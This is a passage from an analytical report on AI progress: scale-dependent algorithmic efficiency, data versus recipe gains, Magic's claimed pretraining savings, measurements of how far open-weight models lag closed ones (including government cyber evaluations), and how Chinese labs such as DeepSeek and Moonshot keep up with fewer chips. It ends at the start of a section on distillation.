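Researchers began with a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Most of these had each cut compute by less than half. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their individual gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold saving relative to an LSTM, the kind of network that language models commonly used before the transformer, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold saving.

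Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with size. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. By contrast, a modern transformer gained from scale at almost the same rate as one without four of the main post-2017 improvements.

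The reason is that the two methods' scaling laws can have different exponents. If reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one, and b is larger, then the compute multiplier grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the compute that the old method would need. With invented exponents of a = 0.06 and b = 0.09, the multiplier grows with the cube root of C, so a new method that needs half as much compute as the old one on a small run needs a twentieth as much on a run a thousand times larger.

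A method of this kind also increases the benefit of any given advantage in compute. With the old exponent in the example, a developer with ten times its rival's compute would have 13% less reducible loss. If both developers switched to the new method, with its new exponent, the developer with more compute would have 19% less. A method that saves everybody the same proportion of compute doesn't have this effect.

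Gundlach and colleagues extended the measured trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over an LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, Hoffmann's rebalancing of parameters and text a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on size, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over a decade. A small developer may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from all the new algorithms.

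These results also make it easy to measure progress when nobody has had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same transformer design every year with more compute. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because it is using one old invention at a larger scale each year, but it stays twice as efficient as a slightly simpler transformer. Ho's eight-month doubling time may partly reflect the same effect, because it covers the years when developers adopted the transformer and then scaled it up.

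However, the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend over about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the exponent would change it greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, which might have scaled better with similar care. The experiments cover neither data nor reinforcement learning. Ho thinks that scale dependence matters, but notes that models improved a lot in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data or something else also contributed.

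Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses an invented example to show why the effect may be small from one year to the next. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company counts a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should instead run its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP and measure how much compute the 2025 methods need to match the result. If they need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, and most of the year's progress would be available to a company that hadn't bought more chips.

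A follower with a third or a tenth of the leader's compute has been using transformers for years and, by the same reasoning, loses only a modest part of each new method's benefit. The large penalties in Gundlach's results apply to developers thousands or millions of times smaller than the leaders, such as university groups.

Those groups also have trouble recognising a good method. An idea that would save a lot of money at full size may look useless, or even harmful, in a small experiment, and many ideas work only in small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a popular competition, people try to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes that the contest doesn't capture effects that depend on scale, and that people have found ways to game it.

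Small labs do publish useful methods. With the technique in Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, a model reads and predicts several neighbouring tokens at once during the first 20–40% of training. This made pretraining two to three times faster in a test on a model with 10 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which were used per token. But because Nous Research has published the technique, Google can use it too.

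### How much of the gain comes from data

Researchers often count better training text as algorithmic progress, because it lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better recipes for building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained models with combinations of these, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Since loss on different texts isn't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

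At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of improvements in model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from the better data without using the new recipe. Together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which is close to the software gain in the nanochat example and below Ho's figure of 2.7-fold.

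The text had changed a great deal. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, the makers of public collections searched the whole web and used trained classifiers to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han warn against dismissing work on models, which they think mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible. Without better ways of keeping the calculation stable and spreading it over many chips, a large run may fail or become impossibly slow, even if the method looks efficient in a small test. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP is too small to show this benefit.

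They also suspect that good data matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training text carefully. A large one can absorb much more, and may learn something useful even from poor text. If its developer filters too strictly, so little text will be left that the model will have to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. The leading developers need even more text because they train their models on far more than Hoffmann's ratio recommends, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

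The importance of data can favor either well-funded labs or their cheaper rivals. All the collections in the experiment are free to download, so a poor lab could have had the whole 12-fold gain without inventing anything. But OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI, and they don't share what they buy. To the extent that progress depends on proprietary data, labs need money for data as well as for compute.

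### Magic's pretraining results

Magic describes itself as probably the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models. *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for about $0.5 million. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, for about $4 million. That model predicted text better than all the open-weight pretrained models in Magic's comparison. Magic estimates that matching it with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million.

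The comparison uses bits per byte, a version of pretraining loss that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Lower is better:

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | Magic, 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP | Magic, 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private computer code | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.194 |
| Recent research papers | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.407 | 0.383 |
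| Worked maths solutions | 0.678 | 0.619 | 0.647 | 0.587 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP, counted the same way. To calculate a multiplier, Magic fitted a scaling law to its own models and used it to estimate how much compute it would need to match each rival. The multiplier against DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48 on code, 45 on research papers and 127 on maths. Against Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was much better at the maths text, the maths multiplier was only 15.

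Magic's advantage over newer models is probably smaller. Magic says that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark appear to be 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, an older model it tested directly. Magic's multipliers over Kimi K2 on the three kinds of text were 31, 41 and 58, so its advantage over the newer models would be between 9-fold and 23-fold. That is still much larger than most individual improvements in method, and about as large as the differences that Mertens and colleagues estimated between ordinary developers and the best.

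Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the network, the training algorithm, the training objective and the data. It tested each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and kept those that seemed likely to still help at larger scale. Many ideas that worked in the NanoGPT speedrun failed this test. By Magic's own figures, its recipe became about 500 times as efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, including a 24-fold improvement in the last two months. Such a fast improvement is unusual, and Magic has not published enough about the recipe for others to see what caused it.

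Magic took some care with the tests. The code came from its own programs and from private collections bought from other start-ups. Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, and another company, Fireworks, checked the rival models' scores. But Magic has not released its own model, and nobody outside the company has tested it. As of early December 2026, no independent replication or detailed rebuttal appears to have been published.

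Even if all the measurements are right, they compare specialised models with more general ones. Magic wants to build AI for programming and AI research, and chose its training data accordingly. It gave low priority to local news, sport and facts about well-known people, so its recipe should do less well on them. DeepSeek and Moonshot had to use some of their compute on these subjects. A rival that cared only about code could presumably also have matched DeepSeek on code with less compute.

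The $4 million also covers only the last run. Magic's earlier full-size runs took another 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the four generations together used about five times as much compute as the final one. At the same price per FLOP, they would cost about $20 million, before counting salaries, smaller experiments and data. That $20 million is still very little by the standards of the leading labs.

A model that predicts text well is not yet a finished product, so Magic also trained its models briefly with reinforcement learning on maths. The larger model then solved 72% of 400 private competition problems, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 98% for Claude 5.1, 75% for Kimi K3 and 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic thinks the other developers probably used orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning, so a score close to Kimi K3's is impressive. The smaller model predicted text about as well as DeepSeek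 V4 Pro but solved only 31% of the problems, less than half as many. More training may close that gap, but Magic's 50-fold saving applies only to pretraining. A competitive product would also need the expensive later stages, for which Magic has not shown a comparable saving.

Magic's larger run used about a sixth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining was just under that threshold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason governments can't easily offset such efficiency gains by restricting research on methods. If some known methods become more valuable with scale, developers with growing compute will keep getting more out of them even if they invent nothing new.

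The result is weak evidence of how far Magic is from the leading labs, because Magic could compare itself only with models whose weights are public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have found many of the same improvements, or better ones, and their finished models did much better on the maths problems. If they haven't but learn how Magic did it, they can run the recipe on far more chips, as Amodei would expect. In Magic's own tests, ten times the compute lowered the loss by a further 4% on code, 6% on research papers and 9% on maths, so a developer with more compute can still get better results from the new recipe.

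## How far behind the cheaper models are

By most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models can do what the best closed models could do three to eight months earlier. The estimates vary because researchers use different tests and different rules for when an open model has caught up, and the lag tends to be longer on tests whose questions are secret. So far the lag has mostly gone up and down, though some observers think it is vanishing and others think it is growing. Researchers track open-weight models, which are only a rough stand-in for cheap rivals because some of them cost a great deal to train.

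### How to compute a lag

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and count the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown from 64 days to 93, because no open-weight model had done better. The highest score at that point was 368, by Claude Fable 5.2.

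This kind of lag is measured against the leaders' earlier models, so their later releases don't affect it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, Kimi's lag was 69 days, and it would have been the same if Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 500.

Nobody can measure yet when an open-weight model will reach 368. If one catches Fable 5.2 as quickly as Kimi K3.1 Pro caught Fable 5.1, it will arrive around January 12, 2027. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, took 175 days to reach a level that Fable 5 had set in June, and at that speed the date would be early May. It could also be later than either date, because the average includes only scores that open-weight models have already matched and leaves out unmatched scores, however long they have stood.

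A lag is also shortest on the day a model is released, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. If no other open-weight model had beaten it before K3.1 Pro came out about 100 days later, the lag would have grown to about 195 days and averaged nearly five months over that period, even though both models were only two or three months behind when they were released.

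### The main measurements

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on its capabilities index from January 2023 onwards. The open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), or about 7 index points. At times there was no gap. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

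Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026, calculating the lag for each day. The average lag was four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the older model is significantly better. If it had required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months.

Open-weight models took about three months to catch OpenAI's o3 if near-ties count, and about nine if they don't. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scores 147.3 on the index. Three months later Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scores 145.8, and the margin of error on that score is much larger than the difference between the two. The first open-weight model to score higher than o3 seems to have been Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scores 148.2.

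The stricter count probably gives a better idea of the gap in early 2026. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, so 8 points take about seven months.

Government testers have found similar or longer lags. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, twice Epoch AI's average lag for that spring. The next leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

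Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete about half the time. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also estimated that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's technology chief called the report partly advocacy, but Mozilla's figure is close to Epoch AI's.

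Several groups have measured cyber skills separately, because a lag there gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download the same capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer of these simulations. It also can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked cyber skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

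Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months in a study summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's own measurement from October, in which the best open-weight model was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier. The cheapest models to run were therefore further behind than the best open-weight ones.

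| Source | Published | What it measures | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter count |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, several fields | 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 |
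| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

The followers usually match the leaders' older models at a lower price. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

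### Public and private tests

A developer can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, or on very similar ones, whether or not it means to. This is much harder when the questions are secret. A spring 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks measured how many months passed between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each of a series of scores. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

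Tuning to public tests is the obvious explanation, but there may be others. The private tests included more puzzles and long autonomous tasks, which may be harder for the followers. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform worse than the originals. The comparison also counted FrontierMath as private, although OpenAI has had access to some of its questions, which may have given the closed models an unfair advantage.

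CAISI avoided the hosting problem when it tested GLM-5.2. It ran the published weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (maths, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
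| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

All good models score near the maximum on the maths and science tests, so those tests are poor measures of how far behind a model is. On the maths test, GLM-5.2 even scored above Opus 4.8. PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, still separates them clearly. On that test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below even Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it at most two months behind. PortBench is only one private test, but the gap to Opus 4.6 is too large to be noise, and a faulty copy of the model is unlikely to explain it.

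A small difference in score can also correspond to a long lag. In July, Mozilla announced that the performance gap had narrowed to 3%. Two months later, it estimated from task lengths that the lag was more than four months.

### One model, several lags

The choice of test matters even when nobody has tuned a model to it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported on July 17 that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building web pages and other things that users see), in a ranking based on users' votes on Arena.

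Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the same model far below the best American ones. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. In a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. However, K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

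Mozilla's figures for Kimi K3 are just as uneven. K3 was within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer terminal tasks, but trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional office work, which means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Most of these scores come from the developers themselves, so they deserve less trust than the government results.

General indexes average over such differences, and each index weights them differently. When Llama 3.1 405B came out, it was level with the frontier on Epoch AI's index but 71 days behind on the one that Raschka uses. The 71-day gap suggests that the model it had matched was GPT-4o. Epoch AI put it two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was newer than GPT-4o, and treated that as a tie. A general index doesn't measure how well a model will do a particular job, which is what a customer deciding whether to switch needs to know.

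### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis make the most elaborate case that the gap is shrinking. They reject following one set of benchmarks over many years, because a benchmark is designed to distinguish between the models of its time and stops doing so once developers have improved their models until all the scores are high. So they divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning, and agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, and they use different benchmarks for each era. They ran most of the tests themselves, and served each open-weight model with the software and hardware in use when it came out.

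In Cloutier and colleagues' account, each era begins when a leading lab makes a new kind of training work and jumps ahead. Other labs then work out what it did, partly by distilling its models, and close the gap. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open-weight models took to catch up with an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

The cycle is convincing, but the evidence that catch-up time halves with each era is weaker. Three eras yield only two comparisons, and the result depends on the admittedly subjective choice of models to represent each era. The comparisons also measure only how long rivals took to match the first model, and a developer that quickly copies the first version of a method can still be slow to match improved ones. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 130 days, but o3 may have gone unmatched for nine months.

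Extending a trend line through such data can give badly wrong forecasts, as Dborin (2026) showed half in jest in *Prediction*. In June he plotted the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index. The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and the extended line reached zero on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on a related index. Dborin hadn't believed the forecast either. When he repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. It had dropped from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

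Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would close the 1.74-fold gap in task length in about 11 months, around August 2027. But the faster rate may not last, because a follower improves unusually fast for a while after learning a new method. Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified.

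The case that the lag is growing also depends on when the trend starts. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since, on both the public and the private tests. The two groups share no questions, so this is unlikely to be a quirk of a few benchmarks. But R1 appeared in January 2025, just after the followers had learned to train reasoning models. A trend that starts at the low point of a cycle will slope upwards, just as one that starts soon after a leader's jump will slope downwards.

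The increase in Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, from 3.5 months to four, is too small to mean much. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's uncertainty interval, and the two estimates use somewhat different methods.

AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cyber skills had shrunk from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven. However, GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months in October may mean that open-weight models had still not matched those jumps, although it comes from different tests.

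This evidence fits a lag that fluctuates around five or six months better than one that steadily shrinks or grows. That might change, for instance if a chip shortage slows the Chinese labs.

### What the public scores leave out

All of these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes available to the public or to outside testers. The leading labs often have better models that they haven't yet released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but didn't release it until the following April. Counting from the announcement would add four months to every lag behind o3. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low partly because labs hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The followers also finish their models before they publish them, so part of the error cancels out. Moonshot, for example, sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before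 the planned release of its weights.

Whether to count unreleased models depends on whether the lag is meant to measure price competition or capability. Customers can't buy these models, so they don't help the leaders keep prices up. But a lab can use them for its own research, and then the lag between public models understates its lead in capability.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. On Epoch AI's index, models without reasoning advanced by 6 points a year, so a four-month lag equaled 2 points. Reasoning models advance by 14 points a year, so the same lag equals almost 5. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling in task length, the 8-point gap of early 2026 means that the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

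## How Chinese labs keep up with fewer chips

Chinese developers offer the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much compute matters. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. According to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), some experts then put the American lead at three years or more. If chips alone decided the competition, that lead should have lasted or grown, but estimates are now usually in months. The experiment is imperfect because Chinese labs have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries and trained their models on the answers of American ones, so the controls have limited them less than Washington intended.

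### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and rated it about level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It put the cost of training at $5.576 million, a figure that people have quoted ever since. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation:

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
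| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so the whole job took about eight weeks.

The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total covers only the official training run. It excludes salaries, and DeepSeek says it also excludes earlier research and trial runs. At the same price, renting 2,048 chips for a full year would cost about $36 million, and a lab that still had to find its methods would need them for much longer than eight weeks. The $10,000 for later training looks especially low because DeepSeek transferred some of V3's reasoning ability from a model in its R1 series, and the table apparently leaves out that model's cost.

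V3's mixture-of-experts design saved the most compute, because each token uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, though, the chips that hold those experts take longer and the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that makes the network more or less likely to pick it. After each training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias doesn't affect how much an expert's output counts, so it evens out the work with little loss of quality.

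DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which takes less memory and runs faster. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, lets the chips keep calculating while they exchange data, which is particularly useful when the connections between them are slow. Another technique, multi-head latent attention (MLA), makes the finished model cheaper to run by storing a compressed record of the earlier text.

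V3 still followed the normal scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3 and predicted 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Apertus, a Swiss public model, has 70 billion parameters and, unlike V3, uses all of them for every token. According to figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), it trained on about as much text as V3 and took about 6 million hours on H200 chips. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter used per token, each of V3's chips averaged about 340 trillion FLOP a second, and each of Apertus's about 290 trillion. V3 used less than half as many chip hours mainly because it needed about half as many calculations, though DeepSeek also got slightly more computation out of each chip.

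### What R1 showed

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model is the same size as V3 and gets its reasoning ability mainly from reinforcement learning. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, describes R1's reasoning as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1 and its training cost as significantly lower.

DeepSeek's algorithm for this stage, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also saves compute. Many earlier methods trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt would turn out. GRPO does without one. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward r gets the score

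A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Reinforcement learning could be very cheap in 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that MiniMax did it for its M1 model in three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, for about $0.53 million.

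Commentators widely called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for the United States, according to Just Security, and chip stocks fell. People who expected cheaper rivals to win thought it showed that ingenuity could replace chips. Amodei saw it as an ordinary fall in costs, when everyone was still spending very little on reinforcement learning.

Both readings are partly right. R1 showed that a lab with a strong pretrained model and a modest number of chips could reproduce a leader's newest kind of training within months. But DeepSeek didn't get any closer after that. Its next major model, V4, appeared in 2026, and CAISI put the larger version about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate, based on reasoning tests, was three to six months.

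### Larger models on scarce chips

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on the new models, gives enough detail to calculate their pretraining compute:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
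| V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek used about three-quarters as much compute for V4 Flash as for V3. It found that the pretrained version of Flash still beat that of V3.2, a descendant of V3, on most benchmarks. This is decent evidence that DeepSeek's own methods and data improved, although the company ran the tests itself. However, DeepSeek used three times as much compute for its best model as for V3. It put its efficiency gains into a stronger model, much as Amodei said efficient developers would.

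V4's biggest saving is on long texts. In an ordinary transformer, each new token is compared with all the earlier ones, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. V4 merges the stored records of neighbouring tokens. Some layers then use only the merged records that seem relevant, while others merge many more tokens into each record and use every record. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory to store earlier tokens. This helps a lab with few chips because reasoning models produce long texts both when serving customers and during reinforcement learning.

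Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes K3's design from the published configuration. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of a record of each one. The other 24 use a form of MLA. Moonshot had already used the same pattern in a 48-billion-parameter model, so it could test the design with less compute before building a model 58 times larger.

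K3 came closer to the frontier than V4 had. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on another, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Chip stocks fell again, but some analysts soon pointed out that a model of this size needs a lot of compute to run, Quartz reports in *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street*. Moonshot also didn't price K3 as a cheap substitute.

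Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai appears to have published the training compute of its recent models, including K3, K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development. K3 is therefore poor evidence that a lab can reach the frontier without advanced chips, and may mostly show that Moonshot can still use them under the export controls.

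Z.ai is trying to get more out of smaller models while also building larger ones. On November 23, 2026, it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models with two to three trillion. But the lab evidently still sees a need for size, since its next flagship, GLM-5.5, will have about three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

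### Where the catching up comes from

Better methods could explain the Chinese labs' position if the gap in compute is small enough. Anthropic's chief architect said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, about ten times the pretraining compute of V4 Pro, and that many took far less. If the real gap was threefold, a follower would need 13 months to close it at Ho's rate of 2.7-fold improvement a year. At tenfold a year, his guess for all of training, it would need about six months, which is close to the measured lag. If the gap was tenfold, the follower would be a year behind even at the faster rate. To be only eight months behind, it would need methods to improve about 32-fold a year, and only MIRI's estimate for followers is that high. So the Chinese labs either have more compute than their published runs suggest or get help that the leaders didn't have.

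Published research is the easiest help to trace. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an algorithm that outside researchers published in 2024. V4 also uses hyper-connections, a published design that splits the channel between a network's layers into several parallel streams and mixes them at each layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It solved this by allowing no negative numbers in the mixing matrix and making every row and column sum to one, so that mixing can average the streams but can't amplify them. Moonshot built K3 with MLA, which DeepSeek had introduced in an earlier model. These labs learn a lot from one another, which saves each of them experiments it would otherwise have to pay for, though American labs can read the same papers.

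A follower also benefits from knowing that an approach works. Every other lab learned from OpenAI's o1 that reinforcement learning for long reasoning was worth the money. DeepSeek could then concentrate its few chips on that one idea, even though OpenAI had kept the method secret.

The knowledge that arrives with people is harder to quantify. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic talent, data and compute, and a part derived from the United States. They count returning researchers in the second part, along with reinforcement-learning tasks that Chinese labs buy and the help that researchers get from American models. Anthropic, for example, has described Alibaba using Claude to build training tasks and study new model designs. Nobody seems to have estimated how much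 any of these sources contributes. tilmanr and Schaeffer focus mostly on distillation, because it may matter a lot and American labs can do something about it.

### The dispute over distillation

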